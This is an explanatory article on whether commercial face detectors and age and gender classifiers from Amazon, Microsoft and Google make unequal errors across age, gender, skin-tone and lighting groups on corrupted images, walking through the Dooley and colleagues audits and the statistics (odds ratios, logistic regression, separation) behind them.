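# Do age and gender classifiers fail some groups more on corrupted images? The evidence and the statistics

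## What the classifiers do and how a gap between groups is measured

Age and gender classifiers are programs that estimate a person's age, or label the person male or female, from a photograph of the face. Large technology companies sell them as cloud services. A customer uploads an image, and the service returns the results as a few lines of data. Websites use age estimates to control access to age-restricted goods and material, and researchers and businesses use gender labels to describe a crowd or an audience.

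These programs make more mistakes when a photograph is noisy, blurred or badly lit. Since 2021 researchers have asked whether the extra mistakes affect some age and gender groups more than others. They disagree partly about the services and partly about statistics, because a gap between two groups can look large or negligible depending on how one expresses it.

### From photograph to estimate

A service starts with face detection, which finds each face in the image and draws a box around it, and then estimates age and gender for each detected face. Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* describes detection as the necessary first step for everything else the service does. Amazon's equivalent operation handles up to the 100 largest faces in an image and returns, for each, a box, a score for how likely the box is to contain a face, and the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth.

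If the detector misses a face, the system gives no age or gender estimate for it. Amazon warns that its detector works best on frontal faces and may miss obscured ones. Microsoft sets a minimum face size of 36 by 36 pixels in an image of up to 1920 by 1080. A bad photograph can therefore prevent detection, or leave the face detectable but make the estimate less accurate. The gender error rate also depends on whether photographs with no detected face are left out or counted as mistakes.

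Early age-estimation programs measured features that engineers had picked by hand, such as wrinkle density and skin texture, according to the white paper *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025). Newer ones are deep neural networks, which learn the useful features directly from large numbers of face images. Their accuracy depends on the quantity and variety of those images, and a group with few of them tends to get worse estimates. The paper also lists uncontrolled lighting, low resolution and cheap cameras among the things that reduce accuracy in ordinary use.

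Scoring a gender label is simple in principle, because it either matches the label in the dataset or it does not. An age estimate can be wrong by a little or a lot, so there are several ways to measure its accuracy. Guest and colleagues define the mean absolute error as the average distance in years between estimated and true age, ignoring direction. The mean error keeps the direction, so it shows whether estimates tend to be too high or too low. Threshold accuracy is the share of people whom the estimate puts on the correct side of a legal age limit. These measures can give conflicting results. With a limit of 18, an estimate of 19 for a 17-year-old is only two years out but puts a minor on the wrong side, while an estimate of 48 for a 40-year-old is eight years out but still on the correct side.

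### What the companies offer in 2026

Amazon still sells age and gender estimates through its Rekognition service. The service's technical reference, *FaceDetail*, lists an age range and a gender among the attributes available for each face, but customers must request them. The ranges for neighbouring ages can overlap. In the example in Amazon's *AgeRange*, a five-year-old might get 4–6 and a six-year-old 4–8. The range can be much wider for adults. *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021), an audit of Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++, describes Amazon's ranges as 10 to 18 years wide, whereas the other two providers gave a single age.

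To compare Amazon's age range with a single age, Jaiswal and colleagues used the midpoint of the range as the estimate. This is reasonable, but it can produce an error even when the range contains the true age. If the service returns 24–38 for a 25-year-old, the midpoint is 31 and the recorded error is six years.

Amazon's gender classifier labels each face as either male or female. Amazon's *Gender* explains that the prediction concerns the physical appearance of a face in one image, not the person's gender identity, so a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings might be labeled female. The company recommends the feature for aggregate statistics, such as the proportion of women among a platform's users, and advises against using it for decisions that affect an individual's rights, privacy or access to services.

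Microsoft has withdrawn its age and gender estimates from general sale. It announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that these and several other attributes would not be available to new customers from 21 June 2022, and that existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It cited the risk of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services, but said it would keep the capabilities for controlled accessibility uses such as its Seeing AI app. As of 2026, Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists gender as retired but age as "limited", which means customers can ask for it if they have a use that Microsoft accepts as responsible.

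Google's face detection returns neither age nor gender. Google's *Detect faces* describes boxes, landmarks and ratings for emotions such as joy and anger, and a sample response from Google adds likelihoods that the face is blurred, underexposed or under a hat. A separate feature, which labels the contents of a whole picture, used to return "man" and "woman". Google's *Vision release notes* record that it began returning "person" instead on 19 February 2020, on the ground that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance. The release notes go back to May 2017 and mention no removal of an age or gender field from face detection.

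Most of what anyone can test today on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google services concerns Amazon. Coverage was already uneven in 2021, when Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson sent corrupted photographs to all three for *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*. Their results cover face detection for all three companies, but age and gender only for Amazon. The Microsoft model they chose returned neither age nor gender, although an older model did.

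### Earlier audits on clean images

Public attention to such gaps began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies named in the first audit had updated their services within a year, according to Dooley and colleagues. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's classifier by then mislabelled darker-skinned women as men 1.5% of the time. Amazon disputed the follow-up's findings about its service. It said its internal tests of a newer version showed no difference in accuracy across ethnicities, and objected that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold, the score below which a user discards a prediction. Both audits measured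 gaps on clean images, which are photographs with no added noise, blur or other corruption.

### The fifteen corruptions

Photographs in real use are often worse than that. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that some errors its customers had first attributed to unfairness came from images that were too dark or too blurry, and that poor image quality can be more common in some demographic groups. To study the effect of quality, a tester can degrade a clean image by a known amount and send both versions to the service.

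Researchers usually corrupt images using the method from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019 to test programs that recognise everyday objects. It has 15 corruptions in four families, each at five levels of severity, so one clean photograph yields 75 corrupted ones. The descriptions in the table are based on those of Dooley and colleagues.

| Family | Corruption | What it imitates |
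|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Grain in low light |
| Noise | Shot noise | Electronic noise due to the discrete nature of light |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Stray coloured pixels from bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A picture out of focus |
| Blur | Frosted-glass blur | A view through a frosted window |
| Blur | Motion blur | A camera moving quickly |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera moving rapidly towards its subject |
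| Weather | Snow | Snow obstructing the view |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window |
| Weather | Fog | Fog around the subject |
| Weather | Brightness | Changes in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast | Effects of lighting and of the subject's own colour |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching or shrinking of small regions |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlargement of a low-resolution image |
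| Digital | JPEG compression | Artefacts of a compressed file |

Dooley and colleagues exclude adversarial images, which somebody has altered on purpose to fool a program, and differences between cameras. They use a computer to apply each corruption to a finished photograph. Adding digital grain to a well-lit portrait is different from taking the portrait in a dark room, where the camera never records some of the detail.

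### Measuring a gap

Suppose a service processes 10,000 corrupted photographs of women and 10,000 of men, each showing a different person. It makes 1,880 errors on the women and 1,994 on the men, so the error rates are 18.8% and 19.94%. The gap is the difference between these rates, about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 11 more errors on men for every 1,000 photographs of each group.

Many audits report odds instead, because the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes works with them. The odds of an error are the errors divided by the non-errors. For an error rate *p*, that is

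odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds are 1,880 / 8,120, or 0.2315, for the women and 1,994 / 8,006, or 0.2491, for the men. Dividing the men's odds by the women's gives an odds ratio of 1.076, where 1 would mean no gap.

The example's figures come from Dooley and colleagues' results on Adience, a collection of everyday face photographs with age and gender labels. They found an error rate of 18.8% for women and an odds ratio of 1.076 for men relative to women. An error here means that the service found a different number of faces after corruption; it does not involve the gender label. The paper does not convert the odds ratio into percentage points, but multiplying the women's odds of 0.2315 by 1.076 gives odds of 0.2491 for men. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds (0.2491 / 1.2491) gives an error rate of 19.9%, a gap of about 1.1 points. The raw error rate that the paper reports for men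 is 19.8%, a gap of 1.0. The two gaps need not agree exactly, since the regression also takes account of age, type of corruption and provider.

The size of a gap depends on the reference group's error rate as well as the odds ratio. If that error rate is 1%, an odds ratio of 1.076 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but if it is 50%, the same ratio adds 1.8 points. People often misread an odds ratio as a ratio of error rates. Dooley and colleagues explain the measure with invented error rates of 12% for people with grey eyes and 23% for people with brown eyes, and arrive at an odds ratio of 2.14, but the brown-eyed error rate is only 1.92 times the grey-eyed one. The two ratios are close when gaps are small, and differ more as errors become common and gaps widen.

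Then there is chance. Another 10,000 women and 10,000 men would give slightly different error counts even if nothing about the service had changed. The standard error describes how much the gap would typically vary from one such sample to the next. For two groups with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *n*₁ and *n*₂ photographs, it is

standard error = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.56 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, here from 0.04 to 2.24 points. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The data are compatible with a gap near zero and with a gap of two points.

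The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true error rates were equal. Here it is about 4%, or p = 0.04. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, the cut-off that Dooley and colleagues use, so this gap is just significant. That does not mean the gap is 96% likely to be real, or that a difference of 1.1 points is large enough to matter.

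The p-value also depends heavily on the number of photographs. With 1,000 people in each group and the same two error rates, the gap would be unchanged, but the standard error would be 1.8 points, the interval would run from −2.3 to 4.6, and p would be about 0.52. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent of one another, which 75 corrupted versions of the same portrait are not.

All of these measures can describe a gap in error under corruption, which is the difference between two groups' error rates on corrupted images. The whole gap may already be present on clean images. A robustness gap is the difference in how much corruption raises each group's error rate. If corruption raises the error rate from 5% to 15% for younger people and from 10% to 20% for older people, the gap under corruption is five percentage points, but the robustness gap, measured in percentage points,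 is zero.

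## The view that corrupted photographs produce unequal errors

The most thorough case for a robustness gap comes from the 2021 audit of Amazon, Microsoft and Google by Samuel Dooley, Tom Goldstein and John Dickerson at the University of Maryland. Earlier researchers had shown that noise causes commercial services to fail, and others had compared the services' accuracy across demographic groups. Dooley and colleagues believed they were the first to study both together on commercial face detection. They concluded that the services make more errors on corrupted photographs of people who are older, masculine-presenting, darker-skinned or dimly lit.

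Most of their evidence concerns face detection. They make no claim about causes, since they could not inspect the services or learn what images the companies had trained them on.

### The photographs

The audit used 66,662 clean photographs from four datasets.

| Dataset | Photographs used | What they show | Source of the age and gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 14,919 | Everyday photographs, each cropped to one central face | Outside annotators, who chose one of eight age ranges |
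| Casual Conversations | 21,444 | Single frames from videos of people who agreed to take part | The participants themselves |
| MIAP | 8,194 | Whole scenes, sometimes with several people | Annotators, who judged how old and how masculine or feminine each person looked |
| UTKFace | 22,105 | One main subject | An algorithm, whose output people then checked |

Google released MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), a set of labels for part of its Open Images collection, in May 2021. Facebook had released Casual Conversations a month earlier. That dataset has more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 participants, according to *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021), which added transcripts to it. Casual Conversations is the only one of the four datasets with ratings of skin type and lighting.

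Some groups are far more common than others in these collections, so Dooley and colleagues took at most 1,500 photographs from any intersectional group, meaning people who share every label. The cap keeps the largest groups from dominating, but the small groups remain small. They took the full 1,500 frames of brightly lit, darker-skinned women aged 19 to 45 from Casual Conversations, but only 48 of dimly lit, darker-skinned men aged 65 or over. They took 3,000 photographs of people aged 25 to 35 from Adience and 895 of people aged 60 or over.

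The researchers then made the standard 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, for a total of 5,066,312 images including the clean originals. They sent every image to all three providers between 19 and 29 May 2021, about 15 million requests in all. The experiment cost $17,507.55.

### Counting faces before and after

Auditors would normally score a face detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real faces. None of the four datasets has such face boxes. Dooley and colleagues therefore compared each service with itself: they counted the faces it found in the clean image and checked whether it found the same number after corruption. They call the result the relative corruption error (rCE). For a service *r*, a clean image *i* and a version of it with corruption *c* at severity *s*,

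rCE = 1 if *l*ᵣ(*i*) ≠ *l*ᵣ(*i*₍c,s₎), and 0 if the two are equal

where *l*ᵣ is the number of faces the service returns. If Amazon finds one face in a clean portrait and none in the foggy version, the score is 1. It is also 1 if Amazon finds two faces in the foggy version. Averaging the scores over all fifteen corruptions and five severities gives a group's error rate.

This measure is useful for studying robustness because a clean image compared with itself scores 0, so any error is due to the corruption. However, the clean result counts as correct even when it is wrong. If a service misses the same face in both the clean and corrupted photographs, the score is 0. The score is also 0 if, in the corrupted photograph, the service misses a real face but mistakes another object for a face, because the number of detected faces has not changed.

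To check whether errors in the face count could stand in for precision, the share of a service's boxes that match a real face, the researchers drew boxes by hand around every face in 772 randomly chosen images, or 1.2% of the photographs. They then calculated each image's precision and compared it with the error in its face count. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two measures moved together perfectly. This is good support for using the count as a general stand-in for precision, but weaker support for using it to compare groups, because the paper gives a single correlation for all 772 images and the count could be a slightly worse stand-in for one group than for another. When the gaps between groups are only a point or so wide, a slight difference would be enough to matter.

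### The error rates

Corruption had a large effect on everybody. The lowest average error rate for any provider on any dataset was 7%. Noise was among the hardest corruptions, and zoom blur was especially damaging on Casual Conversations and MIAP. No provider was consistently best, and the only ranking that held on every dataset was that Google did worse than Microsoft.

The differences between men and women were much smaller:

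| Dataset | Men's error rate | Women's error rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 19.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Casual Conversations | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.7 |
| MIAP | 15.4% | 13.7% | 1.7 |
| UTKFace | about 9.0% | about 9.0% | about 0 |

The services made more errors on men in three of the four datasets. This surprised the researchers, since earlier audits of facial analysis had mostly found more errors on women. In MIAP, people whose gender the annotators marked as unknown had an error rate of 19.3%, higher than that of men or women. The dataset's creators automatically put everyone who looked young into that category, but the rate was still 19.9% without them. Dooley and colleagues suggest that many of these faces are small or partly hidden, which would make them hard for both people and programs.

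Older people had higher error rates in every dataset, according to the audit, although the pattern is less simple than that sounds. The paper gives the Adience results by age and gender as odds. Converting them into error rates produces these figures:

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| 3–7 | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| 8–14 | 17.1% | 15.9% |
| 15–24 | 17.1% | 19.3% |
| 25–35 | 20.3% | 21.4% |
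| 36–45 | 19.0% | 20.4% |
| 46–59 | 18.7% | 21.0% |
| 60+ | 19.2% | 23.1% |

Men over 60 have the highest error rate, and the gap between men and women is widest at that age, at about four points. But among women, the rate is highest at ages 25 to 35. In Adience, much of the apparent effect of old age is a difference between children and adults.

The converted rates also average 18.0% for women and 19.3% for men, while the paper's text gives 18.8% and 19.8%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which for women is 0.8 points, nearly as large as the 1.0-point gender gap in the text. Men have the higher rate in both sets of figures.

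In Casual Conversations, differences in lighting hide part of the age gap. Of the frames of people aged 65 or over, 85% are brightly lit, compared with 61% for people aged 19 to 45. Across all frames, the published odds convert to error rates of about 10.7% for the older group and 10.2% for the younger. The rates are 9.8% and 7.8% in brightly lit frames, and 15.9% and 13.8% in dimly lit ones. The older group's error rate is about two percentage points higher in either light, so comparing frames with similar lighting strengthens the researchers' case here.

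The gap is also clear in UTKFace, where women's error rate is 8.3% at ages 19 to 45 and 11.9% at 65 and over. However, the table these figures come from has enough rows for only two of the three providers.

On MIAP, Dooley and colleagues report a 145% increase in Amazon's errors for the oldest people, a figure VentureBeat repeated. They do not name the comparison group, but it is presumably the middle-aged, for whom Amazon made fewer errors than for the young. A 145% increase means the error rate was 2.45 times as high. The comparison cannot be with the youngest people, because Amazon's odds ratio for old against young is 1.79, and the ratio of the error rates must be smaller than that.

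In Casual Conversations, the audit found an error rate of 9.7% for darker-skinned people and 8.5% for lighter-skinned people. Lighting made a bigger difference than any demographic label, with error rates of 12.5% in dim light and 7.8% in bright light.

Dooley and colleagues summarize the disparities as increases in error of 20% to 60%. The top of that range fits the lighting result, since 12.5% is 60% more than 7.8%. The bottom is too high for gender, because even on MIAP, where the gap is widest, the men's error rate is only 12% above the women's. The paper's "20%" for MIAP probably comes from the odds ratio, which is 1.187. Still, the same groups did worse across photographs that came from different places and were labelled by different people, and logistic regressions found most of the differences statistically significant, so the case for unequal errors doesn't depend on the size of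 any one gap.

Google did not dispute the findings. Tracy Pizzo Frey, then managing director of responsible AI at Google Cloud, told VentureBeat that the audit was "a great example of a novel assessment" and that the company welcomed such testing.

### Six detectors and a stricter measure

*Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, January 2022) tested whether the gaps were peculiar to the three companies' products by adding three detectors from academic research, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. All three were recent, had public code and ranked near the top on WIDER FACE, a standard test of face detection. The paper left out the Casual Conversations dataset because the researchers feared that its licence might forbid altering the images.

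The group then merged the two studies into *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers all six detectors and all four datasets. For the commercial detectors, the researchers probably rescored responses they already had instead of running a new experiment. The paper dates the work to July 2021 instead of May, but the number of images is identical and the bill is the same to the cent.

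The new score was average precision, which depends on the boxes' positions as well as their number. The detector's boxes on the clean image again served as the truth. For each box on the corrupted image, the researchers divided the area it shared with the clean box by the total area the two covered. This fraction is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. They counted a match when the fraction reached a threshold, and averaged the results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

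If corruption shifts a box of 100 by 100 pixels sideways by 20 pixels, the original and shifted boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the fraction is 0.67. That passes four of the ten thresholds, for a score of 0.4. Under the 2021 measure, the shift would not have counted as an error, because the detector still found one face.

Dooley and colleagues argue that the boxes a detector draws on clean images are a better standard for this purpose than hand-drawn ones. A low score against hand-drawn boxes could mean that the detector was poor to begin with, or that it draws boxes in a different style from the annotators. Comparing the detector's output on corrupted images with its own output on clean ones isolates the effect of corruption.

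They also replaced the regressions with rank tests, which do not assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. The Kruskal-Wallis test ranks the scores from all groups together and tests whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. Where it showed a difference, the researchers used Wilcoxon rank-sum tests to compare ranks between two groups at a time and find which groups differed and in which direction.

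Running many tests raises the odds of a false positive, so the analysis uses Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and sets the strictest cut-off for the smallest. Three age groups give three pairs to compare, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The next must be below 0.025 and the last below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its cut-off. The eight age groups in Adience give 28 pairs, which lowers the first cut-off to about 0.0018.

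Corruption did more damage to detection of masculine-presenting people in 19 of the 24 combinations of six detectors and four datasets. It did more damage for feminine-presenting people in four, and there was no difference in one. In all 24, the detector did worse on the oldest group than on the middle-aged group. The January paper, which counted how often precision was perfect, had found one exception to the age pattern, Google's service on MIAP.

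All six detectors were tested on the same photographs, so the 24 combinations are not independent pieces of evidence. If the men in a dataset happen to be in more difficult pictures, every detector will tend to do worse on them. The agreement does make it unlikely that the gap is specific to one company's product. The NeurIPS paper found no systematic difference in gap size between commercial and academic detectors, even though the academic teams had not tried to equalise performance. The researchers' guess about gender is that hair makes women's heads take up more of the picture, but they had no data on head size to test this.

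The gaps in the January paper also vary in size. The paper reports odds ratios for perfect precision, so a ratio above 1 means that the first group did *better*. For women against men on Adience, the ratios were 1.05 for MogFace, 1.02 for TinaFace and 0.96 for YOLO5Face. Dooley and colleagues call the gender disparities on Adience and UTKFace "very, very small" and are concerned only about MIAP, where the ratios ranged from 1.07 to 1.15.

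The age ratios are larger than the gender ratios. On Adience, the ratios for people aged 25 to 35 against those over 60 ranged from 1.21 to 1.37. On MIAP, the ratios for middle-aged against older people were 2.85 for MogFace and 3.34 for YOLO5Face, but only 1.10 for TinaFace. The evidence for an age gap is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for a gender gap, because the age gap is both larger and more consistent.

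### From detection to age and gender

A gap in face detection does not by itself show a gap in age or gender estimation. Dooley and colleagues argue that because detection comes first, a bias in it "will flow downstream" to everything that depends on it, and the later steps may add biases of their own. The downstream effect is hard to dispute for a missed face, which gets no estimate.

Unequal face detection alone can't create a gap in correct labels larger than the gap in detection, and it creates none if the auditor leaves undetected faces out of the calculation. If every changed count in the Adience figures was a missed face, the service misses 19.8% of men and 18.8% of women. If it also mislabels 10% of the faces it finds in each group, 27.8% of men and 26.9% of women don't get a correct label, a gap of 0.9 points.

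The other detection errors in these studies are less closely linked to errors in age and gender estimates. An extra face in the count produces a spurious estimate without necessarily affecting the estimate for the real person. A box that has moved a few pixels lowers average precision but may not affect the age or gender estimate. Neither version of the study traced individual photographs from a detection error to a wrong label. The 2021 audit tested Amazon's age and gender estimates directly, and corruption more than doubled the share of people whose gender was misidentified.

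## How the regression turns errors into an odds ratio for each group

Raw error rates can mislead when two groups of photographs differ in more than one way. In Casual Conversations, for example, brighter pictures hid part of the age gap. Dooley and colleagues therefore fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The odds ratios and most of the claims of statistical significance in their 2021 audit come from these regressions.

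### The model

The data have one row for each version of each photograph sent to each provider. A row records whether the service made an error, the person's age group and gender, the type of corruption and the provider. If *p* is the probability of an error in a given row, the model is

log[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = β₀ + β(age) + β(gender) + β(corruption) + β(provider)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. It can take any value, so the probability stays between 0 and 1 whatever the terms on the right add up to. The software fits the βs by maximum likelihood, meaning it finds the values that make the observed errors most probable. For Casual Conversations, the model has two more terms, for skin type and lighting.

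Each characteristic has a reference category, whose β is zero. In the audit's main regressions, these are the youngest age group, women, clean images and Amazon. The constant β₀ is the log-odds of error for a row in all four reference categories, and every other β is a difference in log-odds from the reference category. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of β turns that difference into an odds ratio. For men in Adience, β is 0.073, so the odds ratio is 1.076.

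The regression adds effects on the log-odds scale, so their odds ratios multiply. In Adience, the odds ratio for an error is 1.359 for older people relative to the youngest, 1.076 for men relative to women and 0.629 for Microsoft relative to Amazon. If an older man's photograph goes to Microsoft and a young woman's, with the same corruption, goes to Amazon, the odds ratio for him relative to her is 1.359 × 1.076 × 0.629 = 0.92. His odds of an error are therefore 8% lower than hers, even though his age and gender both raise them.

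The published tables also give a t-value for each ratio, calculated by dividing β by its standard error. A t-value above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the usual 0.05 level. This calculation assumes that every row is an independent observation, although each photograph supplies 228 rows (76 versions for each of three providers).

### What "controlling for" does

Holding a characteristic fixed means comparing rows that share it. This is unnecessary for corruptions and providers, because every photograph went through the same 75 corruptions and to all three providers. No group faced a harder mix of corruptions or a worse set of services. The groups do differ in age, gender, skin type and lighting, so those still need to be held fixed.

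This can change a result considerably, as it does for a small group in Casual Conversations. The group consists of two participants who gave their gender as "other" and 62 who gave none. The services made errors on 8.8% of this group's corrupted images and 8.9% of women's, a difference Dooley and colleagues describe as not significant. Yet in the main regression the same group has an odds ratio of 1.213 relative to women, with a t-value of 14.

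Lighting probably explains part of the contradiction. According to the audit's counts, 87% of this group's frames are brightly lit, compared with 68% of women's. Bright frames are easier to classify, which lowers the group's overall error rate. When Dooley and colleagues compared frames with similar lighting, the group did slightly worse than women, with an odds ratio of 1.053 in bright light and 1.145 in dim light, even though it does slightly better overall.

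The regressions can only control for variables recorded in the dataset. None of them includes a term for the size of the face in the picture, head angle or the sharpness of the original photograph.

### The detection results, line by line

The table gives the main odds ratios for face detection from the 2021 audit. The third row is not in the paper. It is the ratio for older people divided by the ratio for middle-aged people.

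| Comparison | Adience | Casual Conversations | MIAP | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-aged relative to youngest | 1.272 | 1.139 | 0.918 | 0.866 |
| Older relative to youngest | 1.359 | 1.461 | 1.383 | 1.328 |
| Older relative to middle-aged | 1.07 | 1.28 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| Men relative to women | 1.076 | 1.129 | 1.187 | 0.953 |
| Darker relative to lighter skin | – | 1.097 | – | – |
| Dim relative to bright light | – | 2.076 | – | – |
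| Microsoft relative to Amazon | 0.629 | 1.896 | 0.836 | 1.175 |

In all four datasets, older people's odds of error are 33% to 46% higher than the youngest group's. If the youngest group's error rate were 10%, the older group's would be between 12.9% and 14.0%. This is the most consistent result in the table, but the comparison is not quite the same in every dataset. Adience and UTKFace include babies and children, whereas every frame the audit used from Casual Conversations shows someone aged about 19 or over. The youngest group in Casual Conversations is probably also small, because its comparison with the middle-aged has a t-value of 9, while the gender comparison in the same dataset has a ratio of almost the same size and a t-value of 35.

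The choice of reference group matters. In Adience, where much of the age effect is a difference between children and adults, the older group's odds are only 7% higher than the middle-aged group's. In MIAP and UTKFace, the middle-aged group has the lowest odds, and the gap between its odds and the older group's is about 50%. Someone who read only the second line would think age had much the same effect in every dataset.

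The gender ratios are closer to 1, and the UTKFace ratio is below 1, meaning the odds of an error are lower for men than for women. In MIAP, the ratio for people of unknown gender relative to women is 1.398, larger than the ratio for men. In Casual Conversations, dim light roughly doubles the odds of an error after allowing for age, gender and skin type.

The last line compares providers instead of people. Microsoft's service had lower odds of error than Amazon's on two datasets and higher on the other two. Google's odds were lower than Amazon's on Adience, about the same on MIAP (odds ratio 1.037), and much higher on UTKFace (1.699) and Casual Conversations (2.138).

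### One age gap for three companies

The provider term allows one company's service to make more errors than another's, but the odds ratio between two groups is the same for every service. This is because the model adds the same β(provider) to the log-odds of every group, so the term cancels out when one group's odds are divided by another's. The model therefore gives a single odds ratio for older people across Amazon, Microsoft and Google, even if the actual ratio differs between them.

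Dooley and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each provider, and the results on MIAP differ widely. The third line is again a calculation from their figures.

| Comparison on MIAP | All three together | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-aged relative to youngest | 0.918 | 0.689 | 0.925 | 1.134 |
| Older relative to youngest | 1.383 | 1.788 | 1.287 | 1.124 |
| Older relative to middle-aged | 1.51 | 2.60 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
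| Men relative to women | 1.187 | 1.225 | 1.148 | 1.192 |

The combined ratio of 1.383 for older people is roughly an average of three different results, and it is close only to Microsoft's. It understates the gap between older people and the youngest group for Amazon's service and overstates it for Google's. Middle-aged people have 31% lower odds of an error than the youngest group with Amazon's service, but 13% higher odds with Google's. On this dataset, Google's service does about equally badly on middle-aged and older people.

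An interaction term would let the age gap vary by provider:

log[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = β₀ + β(age) + β(gender) + β(corruption) + β(provider) + β(age × provider)

With Amazon as the reference, β(age) now gives Amazon's age gap, and the new interaction term gives the difference between another provider's gap and Amazon's. On the odds scale, the interaction for older people at Google would be Google's odds ratio divided by Amazon's, or 1.124 / 1.788 = 0.63. If the three providers had the same age gap, all the interaction ratios would be 1.

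Dooley and colleagues also used interaction terms for pairs of personal characteristics. In Adience, the odds ratio for men relative to women is 1.027 at ages 0 to 2, and the interaction for people over 60 is 1.238, so the ratio among people over 60 is 1.027 × 1.238, or 1.27. The main regression gives a single odds ratio of 1.076 for men of all ages. The separate regressions for each provider serve the same purpose as a model in which every term interacts with the provider, but they don't directly test whether the gaps differ between providers.

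The providers sometimes agree more closely than this. In Adience, the ratio for people over 60 relative to the youngest is 1.383 for Amazon, 1.319 for Microsoft and 1.299 for Google. The gender ratios in Casual Conversations are closer still, between 1.125 and 1.146. In UTKFace, though, the ratio for men is 1.014 for Amazon, 0.959 for Microsoft and 0.861 for Google, so most of the apparent advantage for men comes from Google's service. In the 2022 follow-up, Dooley and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting separate odds ratios for each detector and dataset.

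### Severity is missing

The model has a term for the type of corruption but none for its severity, so all five severities of fog, for example, share one β. Leaving severity out doesn't favour any group, because every photograph appears at all five severities, but it does tend to pull the odds ratios towards 1.

Suppose there were only two severities, and the reference group had an error rate of 2% at the mild one and 50% at the severe one. If another group's odds of error were 1.5 times as high at each severity, its error rates would be about 3% and 60%. Averaged over both severities, the error rates are 26% for the reference group and 31.5% for the other, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.31. Both ratios are correct, but 1.31 depends on the mix of mild and severe corruption in the average.

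A gap that existed only at the highest severity would also look like a smaller gap at every severity. The main model has no terms that would let a group's gap vary with the type of corruption.

### Odds ratios in the millions

The audit's regression tables give strangely large odds ratios for the corruptions, such as 3,299,654 for Gaussian noise in Adience and 19,472,611 for zoom blur in Casual Conversations. They are so large because the reference category is the clean image, which always scores zero on the audit's measure. The roughly 45,000 clean rows in Adience therefore contain no errors, and their odds of error are zero. Calculating a corruption's odds ratio means dividing by those odds, so the ratio has no finite value.

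Statisticians call this separation, which means that some category or combination of characteristics predicts the outcome perfectly. The best-fitting β₀ is then minus infinity and the best-fitting β for each corruption is plus infinity. The software searches for a maximum that does not exist, stops after a number of rounds and reports its latest estimates. Near the end of such a search, each round of the usual algorithm lowers the log-odds for clean images by about 1, so one more round would have made every corruption's odds ratio about 2.7 times as large. The odds ratio for Gaussian noise could therefore be three million or eight million, depending on when the software stopped.

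Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, give a very similar example from a survey about visits to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the annual user fee had also visited the lake, and a logistic regression in the statistics program R gave the fee an odds ratio of 8.7 million, with an enormous standard error and a p-value of 0.98. Someone who relied on that p-value would conclude that the fee had nothing to do with visits, even though paying it predicted a visit perfectly.

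The corruption terms in the audit have the same problem. Dooley and colleagues write that every corruption differs significantly from zero for all datasets and services, and cite these tables. But only nine of the 60 corruption ratios in the main table have a t-value that reaches the 0.05 level, all of them in Adience, and none do in the separate regressions for each provider. Their conclusion is surely right, because error rates rose from zero to at least 7% on average. The t-values can't support it, though, because separation makes the standard errors as meaningless as the ratios.

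Separation barely affects the age and gender ratios in the same table. Maximum likelihood makes the predicted number of errors for each group equal the number observed. The clean photographs of older people add no observed errors to their group's total, and they add almost no predicted errors because the model puts the probability of an error on a clean image so close to zero. Removing them would therefore barely change either total, or the odds ratio.

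Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019) prove a general version of this in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*. Separation affects only the estimates of the coefficients that take part in it. In the audit, subtracting any amount from β₀ and adding the same amount to all fifteen corruption terms leaves the predictions for corrupted images unchanged, moves the predicted errors on clean images towards zero, and improves the fit. The age, gender and provider terms do not change, so their estimates are the same with or without the clean rows.

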